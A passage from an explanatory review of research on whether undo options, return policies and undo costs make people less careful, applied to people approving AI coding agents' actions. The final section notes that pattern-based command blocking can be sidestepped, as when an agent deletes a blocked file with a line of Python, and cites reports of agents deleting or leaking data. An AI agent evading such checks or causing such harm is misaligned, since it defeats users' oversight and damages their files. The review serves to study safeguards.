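The second experiment looked at how this affects working memory, the small store in which people hold and use information for a few seconds, such as a phone number they are about to dial. People who had made a reversible decision had less working memory available. They also felt more regret, and a statistical analysis attributed the regret to the reduced working memory. Heidi Grant Halvorson, a psychologist writing for the website Positively Positive, describes what is probably the same experiment, in which people recalled fewer correct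 answers on another task after a reversible decision.

The link from working memory to regret is the weaker part of this explanation. Researchers can randomly choose who may change their mind, but in this kind of analysis they measure working memory and regret and see how the two are correlated. Regret is distracting, so it could have reduced people's working memory instead of resulting from it.

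In *Experience of regret is unaffected by concurrent working memory load*, FitzGibbon, Putt and colleagues (2024) varied the load on memory directly. While remembering either two or five digits, twenty students at the University of Birmingham gambled on one of two wheels of fortune and sometimes learned that the other wheel would have paid more. The extra digits made no difference to their regret. The experiment was small, and regret about a finished gamble may differ from doubt about a choice that is still open, but the result doesn't support the idea that a fuller working memory produces more regret.

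FitzGibbon and colleagues discuss a 2003 experiment in which Goldinger and colleagues asked people how much compensation to award a man hurt by a falling light fitting at a baseball game. People blamed him more if he had moved from his usual seat, especially if they had a small working memory and had to remember something else while judging. Goldinger's team concluded that thoughts of what might have been arise automatically and take effort to suppress. If so, people short of working memory would find it harder to stop thinking about an option they turned down. Yet in Hafner and colleagues' drawing experiment, a demanding mental task eliminated the extra second thoughts about a changeable choice. It is unclear whether people dwell on a changeable decision more or less when they are mentally busy.

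### Which thoughts come to mind

In the three experiments in *Reversible decisions*, the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one came to mind more easily after a final choice. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts this, because it holds that people ease the discomfort of having given something up by coming to favour what they chose. After a changeable choice, the balance tended to shift towards the faults of the chosen option and the attractions of the rejected one. In Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, a member of the group recalls being content on a skiing holiday with skis from a no-returns sale, but wondering whether to exchange new boots for a more flexible pair.

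The finding about final choices may matter as much for a reviewer as the one about changeable choices. If approving a permanent action makes its good points come to mind, the reviewer may be slow to see that it has gone wrong. The reviewer can often still do something at that stage, such as warn the people who received a mistaken email.

An accessible thought comes to mind readily, but the person may not stop to examine it. This may be why the Harvard students who could swap their prints reported thinking about them hardly any more than those who could not.

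### A motive to avoid losses

*How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014) connects reversibility with regulatory focus, a theory developed by the psychologist Tory Higgins, one of the paper's authors. The theory distinguishes two ways of pursuing a goal. People in a promotion focus look for gains and worry about missing them, while people in a prevention focus try to avoid losses and mistakes. Earlier findings led Bullens and her co-authors to expect that reversible decisions would strengthen the prevention focus more than the promotion focus.

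Five experiments tested this, each with a different measure. The right-hand column of the table shows what the theory predicts for people with a prevention focus.

| What the experiment measured | Expected sign of a prevention focus |
|---|---|
| Preferred strategy for reaching a goal | Avoiding what could go wrong |
| Speed and accuracy | Accuracy at the expense of speed |
| Reaction times to whole patterns and to details | Relatively fast responses to details |
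| Feelings about the outcome of the decision | Better feelings among people who usually have a prevention focus |
| Preferred features in a product | Features that guard against problems |

The results generally agreed with the prediction. They all concern the balance between the two motives, so part of the explanation could be that a final decision frees people to pursue gains. The fourth experiment also suggests another exception to the rule that people are happier with final choices. People who habitually guard against losses should feel relatively comfortable with a decision they can reverse, much as Shiner's maximizers did.

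A preference for accuracy and an eye for detail would help someone check an agent's work, so on this evidence a changeable decision might make people more careful in whatever they do next. But the working-memory experiment suggests that it also leaves them less able to be careful, so a reviewer could worry more about mistakes but be worse at finding them.

Förster's part in all three papers calls for some caution. According to Retraction Watch's *University requests 4th retraction for psychologist under fire*, the Netherlands Board on Research Integrity found data manipulation in a 2012 paper of his, and statisticians at the University of Amsterdam later reported strong evidence of "low scientific veracity" in eight of 24 publications. Koopman, Oort and Klaassen (2017), in *Evaluating the Scientific Veracity of PhD Theses*, examined four doctoral theses he had supervised, including the one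 by Bullens that contains these experiments. They reported that she had collected all her data herself. They found nothing against her results but could not test them, because their statistical methods require experiments with three comparable groups and did not fit her designs. Replications by other laboratories would provide stronger evidence than any such check.

### Whether effort moves from before the choice to after it

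The Amsterdam papers are about what happens after people decide, and the University of Washington experiments are about how people decide. Together they suggest that effort moves from one stage to the other, but they used different people, tasks and measures. A study would have to observe both stages in the same task to show a shift.

In *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*, participants connected cities on a map with roads, one at a time, within a limited road budget. A road that looks good at first can use up budget that would have reached more cities elsewhere, so it helps to plan several moves ahead. When participants could undo moves, they planned less thoroughly at the start, improved their routes by taking moves back, and finished with better results than when they could not. Most reversals corrected errors, and people corrected large errors more precisely than small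 ones. This is the best evidence that people can put less thought into a changeable choice beforehand and more into it afterwards.

Kim, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Undoing in human planning*, used a similar task, in which people connected as many dots as they could within a length limit. Long pauses tended to come before a run of undos, which suggests that people stopped to reassess the route and then dismantled part of it. They undid moves more often after errors than after correct moves, though some people used undo far more than others. Kim and colleagues concluded that people also used undo to explore, because a route is easier to judge after playing it out to the end. Planning less beforehand is therefore partly a change of method, in which people try a move instead of imagining its consequences.

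These results fit poorly with a claim on a research page from Leiden University, where the work on reversibility continued. *Choice-related stress and uncertainty* describes people as assuming that reversible decisions lead to better outcomes, when the opposite seems to be true. The claim may be true when the outcome is how someone feels about a poster. In the map task, the outcome was a route that the experimenters could score, and the option to undo improved it. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, the group's 2016 review, likewise contrasts people's expectation of better decisions with evidence of lower satisfaction and higher regret. People could be right that reversibility helps them decide well even if they are wrong about how they will feel.

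In *The effect of option choice reversibility on product option choices and regrets*, participants imagined buying a condominium and chose its optional features. Those who could change the features later without a penalty selected more of them and spent more in total. When the choice was final, participants expected to be more upset about something they had done than about something they hadn't done, and when it was reversible they expected the opposite. If the same holds for approvals, a reviewer who believes an action is reversible may worry more about wrongly refusing it than about wrongly allowing it.

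### Whether the later thought would catch an error

In the example from the first section, a check before approval caught half of the bad actions, and undo succeeded 60% of the time. Without the check, expected harm would stay the same only if later attention raised that 60% to about 80%, by catching about half of the errors that would otherwise have stayed in place.

The thoughts that Bullens and her colleagues recorded seem poorly suited to discovering an agent's mistakes. A buyer who wonders whether the other boots would have been better is comparing two options whose qualities they already know. To find out whether an agent deleted the wrong folder, someone has to look for new information, and a person can dwell on a decision for days without doing that.

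Faults of the chosen option also came to mind more easily, which seems more useful, but people can only recall faults they noticed. A reviewer who believed the action was reversible and skimmed the prompt may never have noticed the folder's name, and so can't recall it later. Light scrutiny beforehand therefore weakens the later thinking that is supposed to replace it. Players of the map game did not have this problem, because the roads they had built stayed in view.

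People who notice a fault in their choice may not act on it. Bullens's thesis, *Having second thoughts* (2013), remarks that people often keep their first choice even when they are free to revise it. The Leiden Psychology Blog article attributes this to a sense of ownership, which makes an exchange feel like a loss. There is less published evidence on behaviour than on thoughts. Koopman and colleagues listed the thesis's other experimental chapters as published papers, but the last one, on behaviour, as a manuscript under revision.

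A further obstacle to reversing a decision may be what psychologists call doubling-back aversion, a reluctance to retrace one's steps or start again even when doing so is more efficient. PsyPost's *Scientists reveal a widespread but previously unidentified psychological phenomenon* describes four experiments that tested for it with more than 2,500 American adults. In one, people could switch to a faster task. The Debrief's *Doubling-Back Aversion* reports that 38.8% switched when the experimenters described this as deleting their earlier work, compared with 65.5% when they described it as preserving that work. The participants had not misjudged how long the tasks would take. A reviewer may mind discarding an agent's work less than their own, but might still be reluctant to use an undo button that also removes an hour of useful edits.

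People may also forget to revisit a decision they can change. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experiment on people who set limits on what others may choose, compares giving choosers a day to think before choosing with letting them revise their choice a day later. The experimenters expected people to set looser limits when choosers had a day to think first, partly because choosers who can revise may never get round to correcting a bad decision.

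### Approving one action and moving on to the next

Unlike the people in these experiments, someone who approves an agent's actions is usually judging an action the agent picked, so the only alternative to think about may be refusing. The reviewer's goal may also be just to get the agent working again. Clicking "allow" achieves that goal, so by the Amsterdam group's reasoning, thoughts about the decision should then fade. They would stay active only if the reviewer's goal was for the action to turn out well.

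The next prompt may also arrive within seconds and drive out any second thoughts about the last one. If the 2011 result applies instead, they will persist and take up working memory, so the reviewer will examine the new action less well, perhaps without having found anything wrong with the earlier one. Over a long series of approvals, either effect could add to the harm from light checking.

The map task gives more reason to expect people to make up skipped effort later, but its players worked on one problem at a time, could see the effect of each move, and could undo moves freely. An approver's situation is most like theirs when the agent works on a single document and its changes stay visible. When the approver handles a queue of unrelated actions, there is little reason to expect them to make up the effort later unless somebody sets aside time for it and shows them what the agent did.

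## Return policies and how carefully shoppers order

A shopper who can return a purchase has a kind of undo option. According to *Customers' perceptions of returning items purchased online*, buyers in the European Union can return an online purchase for any reason within 14 days and get a full refund. Modern Retail (2025) cites an industry report that put the US return rate for online purchases at 19.3% that year. These shoppers can judge their choice again when the product arrives, so shopping is a good setting for studying whether a later check can replace an earlier one.

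### Deciding to order and deciding to keep

*Remote purchase environments* (Wood, 2001) described buying from a catalogue or website as two decisions. People first decide whether to order and then, once the product arrives, whether to keep it. They often can't learn some of the most important information, such as how a shoe fits, until they have the product.

Wood ran three experiments on how the leniency of a return policy affects shoppers' decisions. According to Janakiraman and Ordóñez (2012), in *Effect of effort and deadlines on consumer product returns*, the lenient policy combined a longer deadline, less effort and a fuller refund. They report that people with this policy spent significantly less time deliberating before they bought. Wood found no difference in deliberation between the lenient and stricter policies after the purchase, while people were using the product.

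The drop in time before ordering is fairly direct evidence that an undo option reduces care, because it measures how long people took rather than how much thought they said a choice deserved. If the effort had simply moved to after the decision, buyers with a lenient return policy should have deliberated longer once they had the product, so the lack of any difference at that stage counts against this idea. A null result can't rule out a small shift, and time is a crude measure, because a minute of writing with a pen may reveal more than five minutes of reading its description. Still, if both groups examined the product equally well, the buyers who had ordered quickly did no extra checking to make up for it, though they could return a bad choice more easily if they noticed it.

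Wood also asked whether lenient return policies must lead to more returns, as retailers fear. The endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it, works against this. Her experiments supported the idea that ownership depends more on perception than on possession, so buyers may become attached to a product before it arrives. That attachment helps the retailer, but it makes buyers less impartial when deciding whether to keep the product than they were when ordering it.

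### Ordering more without being careless

Suppose a jacket costs $100 and is equally likely to fit or not. It is worth $160 to a shopper if it fits and $30 if it doesn't. If the sale is final, ordering the jacket without knowing whether it fits loses $5 on average, so the shopper should not order it. Research that showed whether the jacket would fit would be worth $30, because half the time it would lead to a purchase worth $60 more than its price.

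Now suppose the shopper can return the jacket at a cost of $10 in postage and trouble. Ordering without any research gains $25 on average. The same research is now worth only $5, because it just saves the cost of a return half the time. Being able to return the jacket leads this shopper to order more and research less, and both changes are sensible.

*Who Pays for Product Returns?* (2026), an economic model, treats such orders as a form of search. Shoppers pay return costs only on the products they send back, so someone who tries three and keeps one pays for two returns. Shoppers in the model still inspect a product before ordering it, and they don't order it if it turns out to be unsuitable. A quick check can still be worthwhile when a thorough one is not.

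Real shoppers use returns in this way too. *Many (Un)happy Returns?* (Robertson, Hamilton and Jap, 2020) describes people who order several sizes or colours of a garment to see which looks best, and others who buy a product intending to return it once they have learned enough to choose. A return is therefore poor evidence that the order was careless. *Decision Reversals* compares such a return to dropping a course after the first week, once the student knows what the teaching is like.

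A generous policy can also signal quality. Customers return shoddy goods more often, so a promise to accept all returns costs a bad seller more than a good one. The promise therefore gives shoppers a reason to think better of the product and check it less. This complicates Wood's result, since people with a lenient policy may have deliberated less partly because they thought the product was better.

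### What leniency does to purchases and returns

*The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers, which covered 11,662 people according to ZME Science. Overall, lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns, but the effect depended on which part of the policy was lenient.

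| Kind of leniency | What it means | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A full refund instead of a partial one | More purchases |
| Effort | No need for forms, receipts or original packaging | More purchases |
| Scope | More items qualify, such as those on sale | More returns |
| Time | A longer deadline | Fewer returns |
| Exchange | Cash instead of store credit or a swap | Fewer returns |

The return terms that persuade people to buy differ from those that affect whether they send things back. In an example from *Don't cut the tags off yet* (2016), a full refund within 30 days was more likely to influence purchases, while an 80% refund within 60 days was more likely to influence returns.

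Returns rose less than purchases, which is mildly reassuring. If leniency had mainly made shoppers careless, and they had then sent back their mistakes, returns should have risen at least as much as purchases. But careless shoppers may also keep things they should have returned, and counts of purchases and returns don't show how many of the items people kept were bad purchases.

Two accounts of field experiments also give no measure of how carefully people chose. Janakiraman and Ordóñez describe a 2009 experiment in which Petersen and Kumar found that a lenient policy increased purchases and reduced later returns. Branding Strategy Insider's *Motivating Buyers With Reversible Offers* (2022) describes an experiment that randomly gave some customers a strict policy, covering only faulty or wrongly shipped goods, and let others return anything at any time. Returns rose under the lenient policy,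 but so did sales, and profit was 20% higher. The two accounts disagree about whether a lenient policy increases or reduces returns.

There is clearer evidence that shoppers take more risk when they no longer pay part of the cost. Shehu reports in *Free Shipping Promotions and Product Returns* that free delivery led people to spend more on products with a high risk of return, which raised the overall return rate. A field experiment confirmed this. Follow-up tests suggested that customers saw free delivery as compensation for the possible cost of a return, and that the offer also put them in a good mood. This resembles risk compensation, but the offer changed which products people chose, and they may have examined each one as closely as before.

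### Getting round to sending it back

The finding that longer deadlines reduce returns seems odd, since more time should give people more chances to discover a fault. Freling suggests that people grow more attached to a product the longer they have it (Magelssen, 2016, *Study examines return policy effect on consumer behavior*). Janakiraman and Ordóñez found evidence for a simpler explanation, that people put off deciding whether to return the product.

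In the first experiment, students chose between an oddly shaped pen and a $3 gift card. Those who took the pen could exchange it for $3 within either two or seven days, and some had to fill in an online form first. In the second experiment, every student received the pen as a gift. The third used ordinary pens, and students could swap theirs for a better one when they returned to the laboratory for another study, either three hours or a week later. The table shows how many did so.

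| | Short deadline, no form | Long deadline, no form | Short deadline, form | Long deadline, form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a pen they had chosen | 22% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Returned a pen they had been given | 28% | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| Swapped for a better pen | 88% | 83% | 51% | 10% |

In the first two experiments, either a form or a longer deadline alone eliminated most returns. More thought did not lead to more returns. Students in the first experiment who had a week rated the mental effort of deciding at 3.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.2 for those who had two days. In the second experiment, students who had a week and no form also reported more procrastination. The groups were small, so a rate of 22% or 28% represents only eight or nine students. Returning a $3 pen also may not have been worth a trip to the bookstore.

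The third experiment suggests a remedy for procrastination. Students had to come back anyway, and when no form was required, most of them swapped their pens even after a week. Of those who swapped after a week, 47% said that coming back had reminded them, compared with 21% in the three-hour group. A fixed occasion to reconsider may matter more than a long period to do so, provided that acting on the second decision is easy.

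Students did not foresee these effects. Janakiraman and Ordóñez asked 96 other students to imagine that they had received the unusual pen and were somewhat dissatisfied with it. Their average estimates of how likely they were to return it ranged only from 3.9 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and did not differ significantly by deadline or by whether there was a form. People who rely on an undo option may therefore overestimate q, the chance of catching and undoing an error in time, because they overlook the small obstacles that will stop them.

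Janakiraman and Ordóñez also obtained sales records from a university bookstore that cut its return period for new textbooks from 30 days to 12 to reduce returns. The return rate had fallen for the previous two years, but after the change it rose from 5.8% to 6.6%. A comparison of one year with the next can't rule out other causes, and some students said they had found a cheaper copy elsewhere.

This doesn't mean that a short undo window is safer for an AI agent's actions, because a deadline that makes people act sooner helps only with faults they can already see.

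### Why the second look works in shops

A shopper who orders too quickly usually has a good chance to notice a mistake, because unpacking the product prompts a decision about whether to keep it. Trying on a pair of shoes tells the shopper things that no amount of research beforehand could have. The shopper also knows what the shoes are for, and loses the money spent on them if an unsuitable pair isn't returned.

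Someone who approves an agent's actions often has no opportunity to inspect the result, as a shopper does when unpacking an order. The agent may put its result in a folder that nobody opens, or move straight on to the next task. After a mistaken deletion there is nothing to inspect, and the approver will discover the mistake only by looking for something that is no longer there. Even an approver who does look may learn little if the result seems plausible.

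This problem grows with the number of decisions. In a survey reported by RetailWire, shoppers aged 18 to 30 returned more online purchases than any other age group, averaging 7.7 returns in a year. A person supervising an agent could approve that many actions in a few minutes. Inspecting each one afterward as carefully as a shopper inspects new shoes would take longer than checking them beforehand, so a later check saves effort only if it covers many actions at once or if most faults are obvious.

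Purchases are also fairly independent of one another. Returning a shirt doesn't undo the purchase of trousers from the same order, and leaving the shirt in its box for a week doesn't make it harder to return. An agent often builds on its earlier actions, so undoing one may also mean losing good work.

Even in shops, the buyer bears only part of the cost of a return, so what looks to the customer like a complete reversal can be expensive for someone else. Inside Retail's *Retailers tough return policies spark customer backlash* puts the cost of processing one returned item at $21 to $46, and most returned merchandise ends up in landfill. Retailers often don't know how much returns cost them in total. Robertson and colleagues cite a survey of 117 leading retailers in which only 32% calculated the full cost.

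An approver may lose even less from a mistake than a shopper does. A shopper who forgets to return an unwanted jacket loses the money spent on it. But if an approver lets an agent overwrite a colleague's file, the colleague loses the work and a technician may have to restore it. The approver therefore has less reason to check the action at either stage, unless they have to answer for the mistake.

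Shoppers can also check a retailer's return policy before they order, and 81% in the same survey said they do. Robertson and colleagues still suspect that people who get used to easy returns at a few shops come to expect them everywhere. They offered no data on this, but a similar habit could be costly with agents if someone who has often undone file edits approves a payment with the same confidence. A generous refund policy can also reassure shoppers about quality, because a retailer that sells bad products has to pay for the returns. An undo button doesn't offer that reassurance, since the developer of an unreliable agent may pay nothing when users undo its work.

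The comparison with shopping holds best when an agent's action resembles a purchase. If an agent books a refundable hotel room, the user receives a confirmation, knows which dates they need and will lose money if they ignore a mistake. They can reasonably approve the booking after a brief look, then check the confirmation carefully. If the agent changes who can open a shared folder, the user may receive nothing to check, and the person harmed may be someone who never knew there was a decision to reverse.

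## Puzzle experiments in which undoing a move was made slow or costly

In *Planning and the user interface*, O'Hara and Payne (1999) tested whether people plan more when making or undoing a move takes longer. In all three experiments, participants planned more and needed fewer moves when the interface slowed either action.

The first experiment used the slide-jump puzzle, in which two sets of counters change places by sliding into an empty space or jumping over one another. O'Hara and Payne made only the undo command more burdensome to use. The second experiment used the eight-puzzle, in which people slide eight numbered tiles around a square frame with one gap until they reach a target arrangement. In this experiment, the computer stopped responding for a while after every move. The third experiment used the same kind of delay in a task resembling office administration.

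The slide-jump experiment comes closest to testing reversibility, because moving forward took no more time or effort than usual. A lockout after every move slows good moves too, although it still penalises mistakes, since someone who slides a tile the wrong way and then back waits twice without making progress. However, the design is in some doubt, because Chambers (2006), in *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, a thesis that Payne supervised, says the slide-jump experiment had a delay of about four seconds after each move. O'Hara and Payne's own summary is the better authority, but if Chambers is right, none of the three experiments separates the difficulty of undoing a move from the difficulty of making one.

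### Thinking ahead or trying it out

O'Hara and Payne argue that people adapt how they solve a problem to the time and effort each step takes. Someone can judge a move by imagining where it leads, or by making it and looking at the result. Imagining takes mental effort, so people do less of it when trying a move is quick and easy. The University of Washington psychologists had a similar idea, but in their model people finished deciding before they acted, whereas O'Hara and Payne treat acting as one way of deciding.

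Suppose half the moves a person considers are bad, making a move takes one second, and the result shows immediately whether the move was bad. The person can either try each move straight away and undo the bad ones, or think about each move for two seconds first, which eliminates 80% of the bad ones. The table shows the average time needed to find a good move.

| Time to undo a move | Try first | Think first |
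|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 12 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

People can find a good move either by planning it first or by trying moves and undoing the bad ones. Skipping the planning saves time and loses nothing when undo takes one second, but when it takes ten seconds, planning first is faster and also leads to fewer moves, as O'Hara and Payne found.

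O'Hara and Payne had already published evidence for this account in 1998. According to Chambers, their work grew out of a 1991 experiment by Svendsen with the Tower of Hanoi, in which people move a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. People who typed their moves mastered the puzzle in fewer attempts than people who used a mouse. Svendsen thought the two interfaces produced different kinds of learning, but O'Hara and Payne suspected that typing helped because it made each move more laborious. They had everyone type but varied the effort each command took, and people whose commands took more effort solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

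The 1998 paper reported the same pattern for the eight-puzzle, and people who switched to an easier interface kept their advantage. O'Hara and Payne also found a way to measure backtracking by looking for sequences of moves that read the same in both directions. For example, moving tiles 8, 3, 3 and 8 in that order returns the puzzle to where it started.

Fewer moves could mean that people looked further ahead or only that they chose the next move more carefully. Chambers cites a think-aloud study in which people using a high-cost interface made more statements about plans. He then tried to produce planning directly by making people enter three eight-puzzle moves at a time. This did not improve their performance and may have worsened it. A scoreboard that rewarded looking ahead worked better, reducing the number of moves without increasing the total time.

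### How much difference a delay makes

Gilmore, in *Interface Design*, reports a replication with the eight-puzzle in which the computer responded after either half a second or 2.5 seconds. People who clicked directly on the tiles took an average of 93 moves to solve the puzzle with the short delay and 35 with the long one. Making fewer moves did not necessarily save time, since the delays alone add up to about 47 seconds per puzzle with the short delay and 88 seconds with the long one.

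Everyone then used the same interface for two new puzzles. On the less familiar one, people who had practised with the long delay needed the fewest moves. They may have learned to plan, but Gilmore also suggests that a delay gives people time to reflect on the result of their last move. Slowing only the undo command avoids most of this extra reflection, because people wait only when they take back a move.

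Delays can also be too long. In a RAND Corporation experiment, Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971, *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*) had 20 people solve a planning problem on a computer that locked 12 of them out after each set of results. People with a five-minute lockout did better work in less time than those with free access, but an eight-minute lockout was disruptive, especially for experienced users. The sample was too small for the exact durations to mean much.

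People also plan more when a task is made slower or more laborious in ways unrelated to undoing. In *The influence of goal state access cost on planning*, 36 people rearranged blocks to match a target pattern. When seeing the target required a mouse movement and a 2.5-second wait, they planned more before acting and less while acting. Permanence may therefore be only one of many things that make people think before they act.

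The clearest measurements of how care rises with the cost of an error come from a much simpler task. Banovic, Grossman and Fitzmaurice (2013), in *The Effect of Time-based Cost of Error in Target-directed Pointing Tasks*, asked 36 people to click on circles as they appeared on a screen. After a miss, the cursor froze for a fixed time. The average time per circle is roughly

time to the first click + chance of missing × time lost after a miss.

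Clicking more slowly takes more time but reduces the chance of missing, so the best speed depends on how much time a miss adds. Half the participants had the shorter time penalties for missing and half had the longer ones. Both groups also worked without a penalty.

| Group | Penalty for a miss | Average time to first click | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short penalties | None | 924 ms | 3.2% |
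| Short penalties | 3.33 seconds | 964 ms | 1.4% |
| Short penalties | 6.66 seconds | 973 ms | 1.1% |
| Long penalties | None | 952 ms | 1.4% |
| Long penalties | 10 seconds | 999 ms | 1.2% |
| Long penalties | 20 seconds | 1,002 ms | 0.7% |

In the first group, people took about 5% longer with the highest penalty and missed about a third as often. Most of the change came with the first penalty, and doubling it made no significant difference in either group. Banovic and colleagues had predicted this levelling off, because someone who rarely misses gains little by slowing down further.

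People took less care when a miss carried no penalty, but still more than they needed to, moving about 18% more slowly than the model's best speed. *Time-Penalty Impact on Effective Index of Difficulty and Throughputs in Pointing Tasks* reports two later studies with 157 people in total. Penalties of up to ten seconds changed throughput, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, by less than 5%. This suggests that people mostly traded speed for accuracy rather than getting better at the task.

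### The designers' case for undo

Software designers have tended to see easy undo as a benefit rather than a threat to planning. In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart, the interface designer Aza Raskin argues that warnings fail because people form habits. Someone who has clicked "OK" to the same question many times will click it again before thinking. Approval prompts have the same problem. Raskin doubts that a more insistent warning would help, since people will only hurry to get rid of it. If they must type the name of the thing they are deleting, they concentrate on the typing and not on whether they want to delete it. He would let the action go ahead and then offer to undo it, as Gmail does after someone deletes a message.

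Raskin argues from experience and offers no data on users. The argument is strongest for slips, in which people do something they didn't mean to do and usually know it at once. Planning has little to do with slips, so an undo button can repair the damage without worsening the person's judgment. O'Hara and Payne studied moves that people made on purpose and later regretted. An approver can make either kind of error, by clicking "allow" out of habit or by reading the prompt and misjudging the action. Raskin's argument applies less well to the second kind.

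One of his own examples was that he had sometimes deleted the wrong event from Google Calendar and afterwards was not sure what he had deleted. Undo would have restored the event, but only if he had realised that it was the wrong one. In the comments, one reader described accidentally deleting other people's text in a shared document, and asked what undo should do if someone had already typed in the same place. Another objected to delaying emails so that people could take them back, because many messages are urgent.

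Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, took on some of these problems by building an email store whose operators could undo their own mistakes. They cite studies that trace roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error. If an operator sets up a spam filter badly, restoring a backup removes the faulty filter but also loses all the mail that has arrived since. Their system avoids this loss in three steps:

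1. **Rewind:** the operator returns the whole system, including its software, to a point before the mistake.
2. **Repair:** the operator fixes the filter, or makes any other change.
3. **Replay:** the system repeats everything that users and incoming mail have done since, this time with the repair in place.

Replay works because the system records what each user was trying to do, such as delete a particular message, and not what the faulty software did in response. The system can't undo what people have already seen, so if a repair changes or removes a message that somebody has read, it leaves an explanation in that person's mailbox. When the server rejects incoming mail, the system notifies the sender that delivery has temporarily failed and typically waits four hours before making the rejection final. An operator who fixes the fault within that time can still deliver the message. After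 that the system won't deliver it, because the sender may already have acted on the rejection.

In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took almost ten minutes. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original activity, so recovering from a mistake made half an hour earlier would take about 33 minutes in total. This is very slow compared with undoing a move in the eight-puzzle. Such a slow undo should give operators good reason to avoid mistakes while still protecting them from the worst consequences.

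Brown and Patterson expected undo to reduce stress and make trial and error practical, but they had not yet tested its effect on operators. They were planning a study with human participants, and Brown, Chung and Kakes later reported one in *Experience with Evaluating Human-Assisted Recovery Processes*. It showed that the tool made the email service more dependable, but also found aspects that needed improvement. This is evidence about recovery after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't show whether operators with the tool make more mistakes to begin with.

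### Comparing undo with no undo

Two experiments in virtual reality tested undo more directly. In *UndoPort*, Müller, Ye and colleagues (2023) had 24 people collect coins in a maze with eight corridors. In some rounds, people could press a button to jump back to places they had just left. The researchers counted how often people went back into corridors they had already visited. The most efficient version of undo, which restored both position and direction in a single jump, did not increase orientation errors. Such errors are at best an indirect sign of care, since someone may re-enter a corridor out of confusion as easily as carelessness.

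Rasch, Perzl and colleagues (2024), in *Just Undo It*, asked 16 pairs of people to build the tallest tower of blocks they could in four minutes. Each pair worked without undo and with three versions of it. The first reversed a person's own moves, the second reversed anybody's moves, and the third reversed the moves of one selected block. With the first two versions, people found it easier to recover from mistakes and rated the task as less demanding than without undo. Some said that they acted more thoughtfully without undo, and one person wrote of having the confidence to take risks with it. No version of undo significantly changed the height of the towers.

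That result is hard to reconcile with the map game from an earlier section, in which people planned less when they could undo moves but ended with better routes. Undo also helped in the similar game that Kim and colleagues studied. One possible reason for the difference is the tower's time limit, since undoing moves left less time to build. Rasch and colleagues did not record how long people planned, so participants' comments are the only evidence in their study that undo made anyone less careful.

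### When trying things out is safe

The puzzle results don't show that making moves easy to undo is harmful. O'Hara and Payne counted moves, but an extra move does no damage, and a person who reaches the right arrangement after 93 moves has still solved the puzzle. An approver's decisions should be judged by whether bad actions remain at the end.

Planning less is safe if people can see their errors immediately. In the example above, suppose that the person notices only half of the bad moves after seeing the result, and keeps the other half. However fast undo is, one in three of the moves they keep will be bad if they try first, compared with one in eleven if they think first.

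Trying something out is safe only if it is also harmless to other people, so sending an email to see how it reads is not a safe trial. When the tower builders worked on separate towers but one person's undo could reverse the other's moves, one participant complained that their partner kept undoing their progress.

An undo function must also restore enough at once to be useful. Some people building block towers who could restore only one block at a time found that this didn't help or made things worse, and they had to remember the right order. The same can happen when someone undoes an agent's actions one at a time and those actions build on one another.

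When these conditions don't hold, people need to do more of their checking beforehand, but slowing down undo would be a poor way to encourage this. A slow undo also burdens people who checked carefully and still made a mistake, and it gives errors more time to do damage. It may not affect approvers much either. Someone solving the eight-puzzle makes dozens of mistakes in a few minutes and quickly learns how much time or effort each one takes to undo, whereas an approver may go weeks without having to undo anything.

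## Developers who approve the actions of coding agents

Much of the recent evidence on approval prompts comes from software developers, who also have some of the best undo tools. A developer may approve dozens of an agent's actions in a day while working on a project in which most files can be restored to an earlier version. Developers are therefore a good group for testing whether people check less when they believe they can undo an action. Studies from 2026 give strong evidence that developers check many actions lightly, but much weaker evidence that undo is the reason.

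### How a coding agent asks, and how developers undo its changes

A coding agent combines a language model with a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's instructions on the developer's computer. When the model proposes an action, the harness can run it, block it or prompt the developer to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six major harnesses. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot required the developer's approval before the agent changed a file in the project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not.

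Agents also run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Most harnesses compare a command's text with a list of patterns to determine whether the developer needs to approve it. But the text doesn't reliably show what the command will do. For example, if a harness blocks the usual command for deleting a file, an agent can delete the same file with a line of Python.

Developers often have to guess whether an action can be undone, because most approval prompts don't tell them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex asked for approval of a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for both words, and it offered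 not to ask again about that kind of edit.

Developers usually undo changes with a version control system such as Git, which saves a version of the project each time they commit their work. They can compare the current files with a saved version and restore any part of it. Some coding tools also save checkpoints automatically, so a developer can return to the state before a particular request without having committed anything.

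Zhong and colleagues built a more thorough version of this, a file system called YoloFS. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and saves a snapshot after every command. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them.

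Ordinary version control protects less than this. Git tracks only selected files inside the project, and developers often tell it to ignore the large or sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete. No checkpoint can take back a password that an agent has sent to someone else.

These gaps show up in the 207 public reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined. Of the cases where they could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss. The 40% is probably too high for mistakes in general, because people are more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, but that figure is probably too high as well, because people can't report a loss they haven't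 discovered.

### Approving nearly everything

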